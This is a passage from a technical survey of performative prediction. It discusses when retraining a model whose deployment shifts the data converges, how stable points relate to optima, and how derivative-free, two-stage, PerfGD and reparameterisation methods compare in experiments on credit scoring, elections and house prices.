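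Without strong convexity, repeated retraining can fail to converge however weakly the data depend on the deployed model. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with β > 0 and θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y = εθ. Retraining then picks the φ that minimises εβθφ, which for any ε > 0 is −1 if θ is positive and 1 if θ is negative. The model therefore alternates between 1 and −1 unless retraining starts exactly at the stable point 0.

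If the loss is not smooth, a small change in the data can cause a large change in the refitted model. Let the loss be A·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. Its gradient jumps where yθ passes −1. With γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and A = 100, retraining from θ = 2 alternates between −5 and 2.

In the third example, the shift is too strong for retraining to converge. The loss is (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ, so the limit γ/β on ε is 1, and each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, every refit adds 1 to θ, and there is no stable point. At ε = 2, the stable point is −1, but retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15.

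All three examples have convex performative risks, namely εβθ², Aεθ² + (γ/2)(θ − 1)² and (1 + (ε − 1)θ)². In the last example at ε = 2, the risk is (1 + θ)², and retraining moves away from its unique optimum, θ = −1.

### Retraining in the credit-scoring simulator

Perdomo and colleagues also retrained the bank's logistic regression in their simulator at several values of ε. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values and diverged for large ones. The limit γ/β is at most about 0.027 in this setting, and ε = 0.01 was the only value they tried that met it, so retraining also converged at values that the theorem doesn't cover.

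One reason is that β is set by the gradient's largest possible response at any data point, while retraining depends on the average response. Part of that average is the bank's prediction error, which largely cancels between defaulters and repayers, as it did in the curvature of the risk.

In a smaller version with two features, both of which applicants could change, Perdomo and colleagues plotted the path of retraining on the surface of the performative risk. At a small ε the path ended close to the optimum, but at a large ε it jumped back and forth.

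A bank might take a single gradient step after each deployment instead of refitting its model completely. This method is called repeated gradient descent. Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only for ε below γ/(β + γ), even with very small steps, and asked whether the method also converges for ε between this limit and γ/β. A theorem by Lee and Zrnic implies that, with a suitable step size, it converges for every ε below γ/β.

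Finite samples are a bigger obstacle. The finite-sample guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues requires ε below γ/(2β). This matches the convexity threshold only by coincidence, because the factor of two here allows for a sampling error as large as the shift itself. To get within δ of the stable point, the number of samples the bank needs per round grows like 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of variables in a data point. With ten features and an outcome, so m = 11, and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10²² samples, up to a constant.

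### Converging to the worst model

When ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining is guaranteed to converge, but the risk may be concave. The two thresholds differ because the cross term is weighed against the loss term once in the condition for convergence and twice in the curvature of the risk.

The biased coin example with ε = 0.75 and μ = 0 lies in this band. In this example, a bank starts at θ = 2/3, which is an optimum when θ can range from −2/3 to 2/3.

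| Deployed θ | Loss after borrowers react | Loss of the refitted model on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 0.375 | 0.180 | 0.171 |
| 0.281 | 0.210 | 0.206 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the bank's current data. Then the bank deploys the new model, borrowers react, and the loss rises by more than the refit lowered it. If the bank compares old and new models only on the same data, each update looks like an improvement. To notice that the loss is growing, the bank has to compare the loss after one deployment with the loss after the next.

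Retraining in this band can still converge to the optimum. In the earlier example with the loss ½(z − θ)² and outcomes centred on εθ, the stable point 0 is also the unique optimum for every ε in the band.

### The distance between stable points and optima

Even when a stable point is not optimal, it may be close to an optimum. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point θ_S and every performative optimum θ_O then satisfy

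‖θ_S − θ_O‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between them. On the data from θ_S, the best model is θ_S, so strong convexity makes the loss of θ_O higher by at least (γ/2)d². Since PR(θ_S) is at least PR(θ_O),

DPR(θ_S, θ_O) ≥ PR(θ_O) + (γ/2)d².

The data from θ_S and θ_O are at most εd apart, so the loss of θ_O differs between them by at most L_zεd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

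The argument does not use smoothness, mixture dominance or any limit on ε. If the loss also changes by at most L_θ per unit of θ, the risk at a stable point exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ.

For the coin with μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and θ between −1 and 1, L_z is 2, so the bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum is 0.5. The true distance is 0.067. The proof uses L_z only for the optimal model, θ = 0.2, where the loss changes by 0.4 when the outcome flips. Using 0.4 instead of 2 tightens the bound to 0.1.

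The bound rules out no model when it is at least as large as the distance from the stable point to the farthest model in Θ. At ε = 0.75 and μ = 0, with θ between −2/3 and 2/3, the bound is 1, but no model is more than 2/3 away from the stable point at 0. In the example that proves the convexity threshold is tight, if Θ is a ball of radius R around 0, then L_z = βR and the bound is 2εβR/γ. It reaches R at ε = γ/(2β), so it rules out no model once the risk turns concave. For squared error with unbounded outcomes, there is no finite L_z, and stable points can be arbitrarily far from optima.

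If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the bank can add a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² that pulls the model towards its starting point θ₀. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining then converges for a suitable α if ε is below 1 and the parameter set has diameter 1. The risk at the resulting point exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). Anagnostides and colleagues caution that a penalty large enough to force convergence may remove the stable points the bank cared about.

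### Outcomes that jump

Two examples with the loss (y − θ)² and θ between 0 and 1 show that stability and optimality are entirely distinct. In both, the outcome y jumps at θ = 1/2, so no finite ε bounds its sensitivity to θ.

In the first example, which appeared earlier, the outcome switches from 1 to 0 as the prediction rises past 1/2. There is no stable point, but the performative risk, max(θ², (1 − θ)²), is convex and has a single optimum at θ = 1/2.

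Now let the outcome follow the prediction, so that y = 0 if θ is below 1/2 and y = 1 otherwise. The performative risk becomes min(θ², (1 − θ)²), which has two optima, at 0 and 1, with a peak of 1/4 between them. Both optima are stable, and retraining reaches one of them in a single round.

In the second example, it doesn't matter which stable point retraining reaches, because both are equally good. Suppose instead that when θ is at least 1/2, the outcome is 1 only 70% of the time. The stable points are then 0, with a risk of 0, and 0.7, with a risk of 0.21. A bank that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.7 and stays there, because its data contain no evidence that θ = 0 has a lower risk.

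The first example lacks a stable point only because of the jump. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists if Θ is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and ε is finite, however large. If y instead falls linearly from 1 at θ = 0.4 to 0 at θ = 0.6, then θ = 1/2 is stable, but retraining from 0.45 gives 0.75, then 0, then 1, and continues to alternate between 0 and 1.

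### How hard stable points are to compute

Anagnostides and colleagues show that, for linear shifts, finding a stable point can be computationally hard for any method, not just retraining, even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. If the bank accepts an error of δ in the stability condition, hard instances exist with εβ/γ no larger than about 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001.

Another result from the same paper does not depend on any conjecture about computational complexity. In the worst case, any method that learns about the problem only by submitting a model and receiving the refit needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even when εβ/γ is barely above 1.

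When εβ/γ is closer to 1, other methods do better than plain retraining. At exactly 1, plain retraining may alternate forever, but Halpern iteration reaches an error of δ in a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. It mixes each refit with the starting model, whose weight shrinks over time. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that works when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by no more than about δ⁴.

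These are worst cases over all distribution maps. In standard strategic classification, where people change their features at a fixed cost, it is still an open question how hard it is to compute a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this case may be easier.

### Mixtures of models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids two problems, that a stable point may not exist and that finding one can be hard, by letting the bank choose at random among several models. Each applicant responds to the model the bank used. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss than the mixture on the pooled data.

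Their method comes from online learning, where an algorithm picks a model in each round and then incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm has an average regret per round that approaches zero, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the current model.

A population that reacts to the bank's model is one such opponent. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of its T models is stable up to an expected error of the regret divided by T. The loss on the sampled data point can differ from the expected loss, but this gap averages to zero because the bank fixes its model before the data point arrives. The proof does not restrict how the data respond, so it holds even if the distribution map jumps. They cite an example from Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood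 of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted risk that triggers extra help.

For strongly convex losses, one no-regret algorithm is to refit on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. When the outcome flips against the prediction, starting at θ = 0, this gives the models

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

They converge to the optimum, 1/2. The mixture's error here is at most (log T + 1)/T, which is less than 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. If the loss is only convex, online gradient descent has an error proportional to 1/√T.

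In return, the bank gives up a single stable model. It has to keep using old models, including poor ones from the early rounds. A stable mixture also doesn't guarantee low risk. For the coin at ε = 0.75 and μ = 0, refitting on all past data multiplies θ by 1 − 0.25/t in round t. The models still approach θ = 0, the worst model, but more slowly than with ordinary retraining.

### Neural networks and other nonlinear models

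The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, but squared error is strongly convex in the network's prediction. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this to prove the first convergence results for retraining without convexity in the parameters. It assumes that the data depend on the model only through its predictions, and measures the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ on the original population.

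In this distance, retraining contracts by the factor √(Cε_χ)·M/γ, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction and M is its largest slope. The constant ε_χ limits how far the data can shift, and C limits how much deployment can thin out any part of the population. The result requires that the average of two models' predictions is also the prediction of some available model. Networks of a fixed size lack this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a stable predictor if twice the factor is below 1. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network approximates the ideal predictions better.

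The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues requires a stricter limit on the data. They measure shifts by the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one distribution has data where the other has none. This rules out the original credit-scoring simulator, which moves each applicant in the dataset to a new point. The theorem would be false if shifts were measured by the Wasserstein distance, which allows such moves. For example, suppose that a model predicts ax/ε, with a between 1 and 3, that deployment places every x at εa, and that the loss is smallest when the prediction is 15/4. Each refit replaces a by 15/(4a), so retraining can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 for every positive ε.

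Mofakhami and colleagues changed the simulator so that the bank rejects an applicant with probability f + δ, where the predicted risk f lies between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant draws new values for the features that applicants can change. A larger δ gives the prediction less influence over who is rejected, and the theory guarantees convergence for a network when δ is above about 0.67. As predicted, a network with six hidden units converged when δ was 0.7 and when it was 0.9.

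Kernel methods, which fit a linear model after mapping the features into a larger space, keep strong convexity in the parameters. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, minimise ½‖θ‖² plus c times the average hinge loss, where the user chooses c. They define the sensitivity ε by how much a model's prediction errors change between two induced datasets, and prove that retraining contracts by the factor εc. A user can try to ensure convergence by lowering c, but the model then fits the data less closely. The user also has to measure ε again after each change, because its definition involves the refitted models, which depend on c.

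For general non-convex losses, *SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition than stability. It seeks a model at which the gradient of the expected loss, on the data that the model induces, is close to zero. Such a model need not be stable. For example, with the loss (θ² − 1)² and data that never change, the gradient is zero at θ = 0, although the loss there is the highest between −1 and 1.

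The algorithm takes small gradient steps and deploys the model after each one. To reduce sampling noise, it periodically computes the full gradient and uses it to correct the steps that follow. These corrections go out of date as the data distribution shifts in response to the deployed models. After T steps, the squared gradient is at most of order 1/T plus an error of order ε² + ε⁴, which more steps do not remove. An earlier guarantee by Li and Wai (2024) had a slower rate of 1/√T and a remaining error that grew with the sampling noise.

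### Data that also drift on their own

Retraining converges more easily when part of the data does not depend on the model. In Lee and Zrnic's setting, a share α of the data comes from an outside distribution, and each refit shrinks the distance to the current stable point by a factor of (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half of the data does not depend on the model, retraining converges for ε up to twice as large. The convexity threshold rises in the same proportion, so there is still a range of ε between the two thresholds in which retraining can converge to the worst model.

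But the stable point now moves whenever the outside distribution changes. Lee and Zrnic therefore take each deployed model's excess risk over the stable point of its round and add these up across rounds. For retraining, this total is at most a constant times the initial distance to the stable point plus the total distance that the stable point moves.

This was tested in simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside distribution was redrawn at random in every round, retraining did best if the outside distribution's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, retraining did best if all of the data came from it.

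## Algorithms that reach the optimum when the risk is convex

If the performative risk is convex, moving downhill leads to an optimum, but the bank still has to find the downhill direction. As before, the gradient of the risk is the sum of a model part, ∇₂DPR(θ, θ), and a shift part, ∇₁DPR(θ, θ). The model part is the average gradient of the loss on the current data, which the bank can compute from its records. The shift part is the rate at which the current model's expected loss changes as the data respond to a new deployment. Records collected under a single model contain no information about the shift part.

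Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from earlier, in which outcomes have a normal distribution with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The model part is (1 − ε)θ, the shift part is −ε(1 − ε)θ, and they add up to (1 − ε)²θ. With ε = 2 and θ = 1, the parts are −1 and 2, so the gradient is 1 and the bank should lower θ. Using the model part alone, the bank would raise θ, because the outcomes average 2 and the prediction is only 1. Raising θ would be correct if the outcomes averaged 2 under every model, and the bank's records would look the same in that case. To tell the two cases apart, the bank has to deploy at least one other model.

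### Descent without a gradient

The approach that assumes least about the response is derivative-free descent, also called zeroth-order optimisation. Miller and colleagues use a version that Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan published in 2004. In each round, the bank

1. picks a random direction u of length 1 and deploys θ + δu, for some small δ;
2. measures the average loss after people have reacted;
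3. multiplies this loss by (d/δ)u, where d is the number of parameters, to get an estimate of the gradient;
4. takes a step against the estimate.

The estimate is close to the true gradient when averaged over all directions, but a single estimate can be far off. In the example above, with ε = 2, the performative risk is ½ + ½θ². At θ = 1 with δ = 0.1, the bank measures a risk of 1.105 if it raises θ and 0.905 if it lowers θ. The two gradient estimates are 11.05 and −9.05, which average to the true gradient, 1. A larger δ makes the individual estimates less extreme, but for most risks it also adds bias, because the bank then measures the risk further from θ.

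The bank could instead deploy both θ + δu and θ − δu and use the difference between the two losses. In this example, that gives 1 every time if the bank measures each risk exactly. In practice, different people react to each model, so their random variation does not cancel, and dividing by 2δ magnifies it.

Derivative-free methods require no knowledge of how the data respond. For convex risks, Miller and colleagues cite a rate of about d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk, where d is the number of parameters and logarithmic factors are ignored. With 20 parameters and Δ = 0.01, d²/Δ² is 4 million.

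Much of the recent work does not assume convexity and instead bounds the number of samples needed to reach a point where the gradient has length at most g. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, prove that about d²/g⁶ samples are enough if the bank averages over several random directions before each step. If the second derivatives of the risk also change at a bounded rate, d²/g⁵ are enough. Their earlier bound, in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024), was d^4.5/g⁶. With d = 20 parameters, the newer d²/g⁶ bound is smaller by a factor of about 1,800, ignoring constants. Averaging helps because an estimate from a single direction, even without noise, gives only the slope along that direction.

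The new bound is less of an advance for convex risks than it seems. If the risk is λ-convex with λ > 0, a gradient of length g means that the risk is within g²/(2λ) of its minimum, so the new bound amounts to d²/Δ^2.5, slightly worse than d²/Δ². The methods that match d²/Δ² assume a bounded loss and enough structure to make the risk convex, according to Hikima and Takeda's overview of earlier work, but their own method needs neither assumption.

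### Learning the shift first

Derivative-free descent uses each deployment only to measure the risk at one point, and ignores what the data reveal about people's reactions. Suppose the bank knows that the data follow a location family, z = z₀ + Mθ, but does not know the matrix M. It can then estimate M once and predict the data under any model. Miller and colleagues turn this into a two-stage method, which uses 2n samples:

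1. Deploy n models with random parameters, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and collect one data point under each.
2. Estimate M by a least-squares regression of the data points on the parameters.
3. Deploy θ = 0 and collect n more data points, which show the data without any reaction.
4. Writing M̂ for the estimate, choose the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z + M̂θ; θ) over the n points from step 3.

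Step 4 needs no further deployments. In the election example, a forecast shifts the margin by a·θ. If â is the estimate of a, the predicted residual under model θ is y + â·θ − x·θ, so the last step is an ordinary regression of y on x − â.

If m, the number of variables in a data point, is comparable to d, the method needs only about d/Δ samples. With 20 parameters and Δ = 0.01, d/Δ is 2,000, whereas d²/Δ² is 4 million. The method needs fewer samples for two reasons. First, the error in M̂ shrinks like √((d + m)/n). Second, this error causes a proportional error in the gradient of the simulated risk. Under strong convexity, the excess risk grows only with the square of the gradient error, so it shrinks like (d + m)/n.

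The election example with one feature of variance 1, b = 1 and a = 2 shows that the excess risk grows roughly with the square of the error in a. The optimum was θ = 0.2, with a risk of 0.4 excluding noise. A bank or pollster who estimates a as 1.9 chooses θ = 0.217, which raises the risk by about 0.0007. An estimate of 1.8 leads to θ = 0.236 and raises the risk by about 0.0032. Doubling the error in a therefore makes the excess risk more than four times as large.

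The full bound also covers the randomness of the n points from step 3. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess risk is at most a constant times

(d + m + log(1/η))/n + 1/(ηn).

This rate requires more than convexity. Miller and colleagues assume that their bound for location-scale families gives a positive λ, so the performative risk is strongly convex. The simulated risk then stays strongly convex if the error in M̂ is small. They also assume that the loss has a bounded slope in both the data and the parameters, that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and that extreme values of z₀ are rare. Squared error with normally distributed outcomes has an unbounded slope, so the theorem does not strictly cover the election example. The constant also depends on the strength of the response, and one term in the proof grows with the sixth power of the size of M.

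### Estimating the shift part from the density

A third approach is ordinary gradient descent with an estimate of the shift part added at each step. Izzo and colleagues call their version performative gradient descent, or PerfGD. It relies on the identity

∇₁DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇ log p_θ(Z)],

where p_θ is the probability density of the data under model θ. The factor ∇ log p_θ(z), called the score, is the relative rate at which the data point z becomes more common as θ changes. If points with a high loss become more common, the shift part is positive.

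In the simple case of the biased coin with μ = 0, applicants with X = 1 repay with probability p = 1/2 + εθ. As θ grows, the probability of repayment rises at the relative rate ε/p and the probability of default falls at the relative rate ε/(1 − p). Weighting the two losses by these rates, with the default rate counted as negative, and averaging gives ε[(1/2 − θ)² − (1/2 + θ)²] = −2εθ. Applicants with X = −1 give the same value, which matches the slope of the coin's decoupled risk in its first argument.

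The bank does not know how p_θ depends on θ. Izzo and colleagues assume that it knows the family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a fixed variance, and can estimate the parameters of the current distribution from a sample. PerfGD then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the first few steps using the model part only, and record the estimated mean of the data after each.
2. At each later step, compare recent changes in the mean with recent changes in θ to estimate how the mean responds.
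3. Insert this estimate into the formula for the shift part, add the model part, and take a gradient step.

In a pricing experiment with five goods, PerfGD first raised prices towards the cap, as repeated gradient descent does. Once it had estimated the shift part of the gradient, it reversed direction and reached the optimal prices. In a simulated spam filter, its final performative risk was about 9% lower than that of repeated gradient descent, and in a linear regression with a strong response, its risk was less than a tenth as high.

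The convergence theorem is much narrower than the experiments. It covers one parameter and a one-dimensional normal distribution with fixed variance, and it requires a bounded loss, which excludes the pricing problem with normal demand. Izzo and colleagues also assume that the performative risk is convex, which the conditions from earlier sections can justify. If every estimate of the mean is within s of the truth, the smallest squared gradient after T steps is of order √(1/T + s^(4/5)). Up to a constant factor, running longer therefore stops helping after about s^(−4/5) steps, or 40 when s = 0.01.

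The theorem also requires that the estimated gradient never gets too small, because PerfGD estimates how the data respond from changes in its own parameters. For the seller whose mean demand is 10 − 2θ, mean demand is zero at a price of 5, so the model part of the gradient is zero and the first steps barely change the price. PerfGD then has too little variation to estimate the response, even though the shift part is 10 and the best price is 2.5.

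*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* fixes this by deploying models specifically to compare them. At every step, the seller deploys the current model and two slightly altered models for each parameter, one with the parameter raised and one with it lowered, so a model with d parameters needs 2d + 1 deployments per step. The method converges for many families of distributions, including Poisson, Bernoulli and normal, and for losses that grow no faster than a polynomial in the data. A variant uses fewer deployments by updating the estimated response for only one parameter at a time and reusing the rest, but it has no proof of convergence.

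If the risk is strongly convex, a bound on its gradient implies a bound on the excess risk Δ, so all of these rates can be compared in terms of Δ.

| Method | What the bank must know about the response | Samples, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free, bounded loss | Nothing | d²/Δ² |
| Derivative-free, several directions (2025) | Nothing | d²/Δ^2.5 |
| Two-stage | Each data point shifts linearly with θ | d/Δ |
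| PerfGD | Normal distribution with fixed variance | d^1.5/Δ² |
| Deliberate comparisons (2026) | Family of distributions | d^2.5/Δ^2.5 |

The rate for PerfGD leaves out an error that may remain however many samples the bank collects. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the rate of the 2026 method improves to d²/Δ^2.5 if the seller changes the model in random directions instead of one parameter at a time. This matches the 2025 method's rate, so knowing the family of distributions has not yet led to a better guarantee under weak assumptions. The 2026 method did converge faster in simulations, but on a location family a two-stage method was faster still, as expected when its model of the response is correct.

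### Estimating the shift part from the movement of the data

The score-based formula uses only the value of the loss at each data point. If the bank knows how each data point moves when θ changes, it can also use the slope of the loss. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* develops this idea for its push-forward model. For a shift z = u + Πθ, the chain rule gives

∇₁DPR(θ, θ) = Πᵀ E[∇_z ℓ(Z; θ)].

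The bank averages the gradient of the loss with respect to z over its current data and multiplies by Πᵀ. Statisticians call this a reparameterisation estimator. It needs Π but not the density of the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by such requirements, and treat a model of how points move as a weaker requirement than a model of the full density because it is easier to obtain.

Cyffers and colleagues compare the two estimators when u has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² in each of d directions, and the loss is ½‖z − θ‖². Both are correct on average. With n samples, the covariance of the reparameterisation estimator is σ²ΠᵀΠ/n. For the score-based estimator, write a = Πθ − θ for the average prediction error. Its covariance is ΠᵀCΠ/n, where

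C = ¼[(d² + 6d + 8)σ² + 2(d + 4)‖a‖² + ‖a‖⁴/σ²]I + aaᵀ.

The d² comes from multiplying each score by the whole loss, which adds up the random errors in all d directions. Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces this noise without changing the estimate's average, because the score averages zero. With the best constant, C falls to ((1 + d/2)σ² + ‖a‖²)I + aaᵀ. The table gives the variances at θ = 0, where a = 0, as multiples of the reparameterisation estimator's variance.

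| Number of variables d | Score-based, best constant subtracted | Score-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 42 |
| 100 | 51 | 2,652 |

With ten variables, the bank would need 42 times as many samples to estimate the shift part equally well from scores, or 6 times as many with the best constant. When a is not zero, the plain score-based estimator is also unreliable for data with little noise, because the term ‖a‖⁴/σ² grows as σ shrinks.

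These formulas require Π to be known and hold for one loss and one distribution. The reparameterisation estimator also fails for the biased coin, because a small change in θ flips a few outcomes between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. No outcome changes smoothly with θ, so the chain rule does not apply. The score-based estimator works because the probabilities do change smoothly.

Descent with the reparameterisation estimator converges to the optimum if the risk is convex and the steps are small enough. The result for non-increasing losses, such as the logistic loss, shows that the risk is convex when only one class reacts and makes itself harder to recognise. If Π is unknown, the bank can start with an estimate of zero and update it after each deployment by a ridge regression of class 0's features on the deployed parameters. Cyffers and colleagues have no proof that this version converges.

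### Tests on elections and credit scoring

Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method and derivative-free descent against two gradient methods for finding stable points. Greedy SGD redeploys the model after every data point, and lazy SGD collects k² samples for its kth update. They ran every method 50 times in each setting.

The first test was an election forecast with 20 features, where the performative risk is convex at any sensitivity ε. The test used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. At ε = 0.01, greedy and lazy SGD came close to the lowest risk. At ε = 100, they made no progress, and the two-stage method and derivative-free descent did far better. The two-stage method needed about as many samples as at ε = 0.01, but derivative-free descent became much slower.

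The size of the contrast follows from the set-up. The stable model has the true coefficients, which are drawn from a standard normal distribution. At ε = 0.01, voters' reactions add only about 0.00005 to its risk on average, while unpredictable noise adds 0.005. At ε = 100, the reactions add about 5,000, whereas a model with all coefficients at zero causes no reaction and has an average risk of at most about 0.1.

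Derivative-free descent was also hard to tune. For the election, a search over settings led to δ = 10, which equals the radius of the set of allowed models, and the results still varied a lot between runs.

The second test used the credit-scoring simulator with a penalty of 0.002 and coefficient vectors of length at most 10. At ε = 0.0001, which is below the threshold γ/(2β), the risk is provably convex. The two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples. Derivative-free descent had not fully converged after a million, but both methods were clearly more accurate than greedy and lazy SGD.

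This is probably because the two gradient methods were still far from the stable point. Miller and colleagues instead take it as evidence that stable points can be much worse than optima even below the threshold, but that is unlikely to be the explanation here. Since the coefficient vector has length at most 10, the loss changes by at most 10 per unit of the features. By the distance bound of Perdomo and colleagues, a stable point is at most 2 × 10 × 0.0001/0.002 = 1 away from the optimum. Its risk exceeds the minimum by at most 10 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.001, whereas predicting a 50% chance of default for everyone has a risk of 0.69.

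At ε = 100, far above the threshold, none of the four methods has a guarantee. The two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Greedy and lazy SGD settled quickly and improved little after 10,000 samples. Derivative-free descent never reached a useful accuracy, despite extensive tuning.

The strength of the reaction may explain why. At ε = 100, a coefficient of just 0.01 moves a feature by a full standard deviation. A good model therefore probably gives almost no weight to the three features that applicants can change and relies on the other seven. The two-stage method can find such a model in simulation. Derivative-free descent used δ = 1, so each trial deployment could move applicants' features by up to 100 standard deviations, which would obscure any information about the slope. The two-stage method also had the advantage of a correct model of the response, because the simulator is exactly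 a location family.

### Tests on simulated classes and house prices

Cyffers and colleagues compared their estimator with the score-based one and with repeated gradient descent, with and without a ridge penalty. In the first test, a logistic classifier separated two classes, each a bell curve in two dimensions. Class 1 stayed at the origin, while class 0 started at (−1, −1) and moved by up to (0.1θ₁, 0.9θ₂). All methods performed alike when the data did not react to the classifier, but when they did, the methods that estimated the shift part were more accurate. The ridge penalty kept the coefficients smaller, which limited the reaction without modelling it.

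The second test used seven features, two of which class 0 could change, and the squared loss. Each method took 25 steps with 1,000 samples per step. When the data had little noise, the score-based estimates varied so much that the classifier could not learn, as expected from the term ‖a‖⁴/σ². Where both methods converged, reparameterisation was faster. Learning Π during training gave nearly the same accuracy as knowing it in advance.

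Convexity does not explain why this second test succeeded. Class 0 has a nonzero mean on two features that it cannot change. Under the squared loss, these features, like an intercept, make the performative risk nonconvex far enough from zero. A search that starts near zero may never reach that region.

The third test used a public housing dataset and a logistic model that predicts whether a home's price is high. Cyffers and colleagues let sellers adjust three features, reasoning that a seller can advertise an extra room as a bedroom but cannot change the location. Over 20 runs of 15 steps with 18,000 samples each, descent with the reparameterisation estimator converged faster than repeated gradient descent, and its accuracy advantage grew as sellers reacted more strongly. The sellers' reactions were simulated as shifts proportional to the coefficients, so this test too used the form of response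 that the method assumes.

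## Finding the optimum when the risk is not convex

Convexity is sufficient for descent to reach an optimum, but it is not necessary. Suppose a seller sets a price θ, and mean demand is a·exp(−bθ), so that every one-unit price rise loses the same percentage of sales. With the loss −zθ, as in the earlier example with linear demand, the performative risk is the negative of revenue:

PR(θ) = −aθ exp(−bθ).

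The slope of the risk, a(bθ − 1)exp(−bθ), is negative below the price 1/b and positive above it. The risk's only stationary point is therefore its minimum, at 1/b. But its curvature, ab(2 − bθ)exp(−bθ), is negative for prices above 2/b. With a = 100 and b = 0.5, the best price is 2 and the risk is convex only below 4. A seller who starts at 10 and keeps adjusting the price in the direction that lowers the risk still ends at 2.

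Mixture dominance fails here at every positive price because the data term, −ab²θ exp(−bθ), is negative. At prices above 2/b, this term is larger in magnitude than the cross term.

Kehrenberg and colleagues write that iterative methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk is convex. The example shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. Descent only needs the slope of the risk to always lead towards an optimum, and several conditions weaker than convexity ensure this.

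### Conditions weaker than convexity

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, brought these conditions from the optimisation literature into performative prediction. In the table, θ* is the minimiser of f nearest to θ, c is a positive constant, and the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit change in θ.

| Condition | Requirement for every θ | Effect of one step of gradient descent |
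|---|---|---|
| Weak strong convexity | f(θ*) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ* − θ) + (c/2)‖θ* − θ‖² | Multiplies the squared distance to θ* by at most 1 − c/L |
| Restricted secant inequality | ∇f(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ c‖θ − θ*‖² | Multiplies the squared distance to θ* by at most 1 − c²/L² |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality | ½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ c(f(θ) − f(θ*)) | Multiplies the excess f(θ) − f(θ*) by at most 1 − c/L |

The first condition requires the inequality that defines strong convexity to hold only for pairs of points in which the second is a minimiser. The restricted secant inequality requires the downhill direction to point at least partly towards θ*. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality requires only that the slope be steep wherever the risk is well above its minimum. Each condition implies the next, though the constant may shrink.

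The last guarantee holds because a gradient step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(θ)‖²/(2L), which, by the inequality, is at least c/L times the excess. The first row also uses a step size of 1/L, and the second uses c/L². Under each of the three conditions, every stationary point is a global minimum, but there may be several minimisers.

In the exponential-demand example with a = 100 and b = 0.5, the risk is convex only if prices are capped at 4 or lower, while weak strong convexity holds for any cap below about 5.6. The other two conditions hold under any cap, but their constants shrink quickly as the cap rises because the risk is nearly flat at high prices. Gradient descent with step size 1/L = 0.01 takes about 100 steps to lower the price from 10 to 4, and about 5,600 steps to lower it from 20 to 4.

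As noted earlier, derivative-free methods and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* guarantee only a point where the gradient has length at most g. If the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds, the risk at such a point is within g²/(2c) of the minimum, as it is under strong convexity.

### Zhao's theorems and the stable optimum

Zhao asks when the performative risk inherits these conditions from the expected loss at a fixed distribution. Let θ_O be a performative optimum. The first theorem assumes smoothness β, sensitivity ε, mixture dominance, and weak strong convexity with constant c for the expected loss on the single distribution D(θ_O). It also assumes that θ_O is stable. If ε is at most c/(2β), then for every θ

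PR(θ_O) ≥ PR(θ) + ∇PR(θ)·(θ_O − θ).

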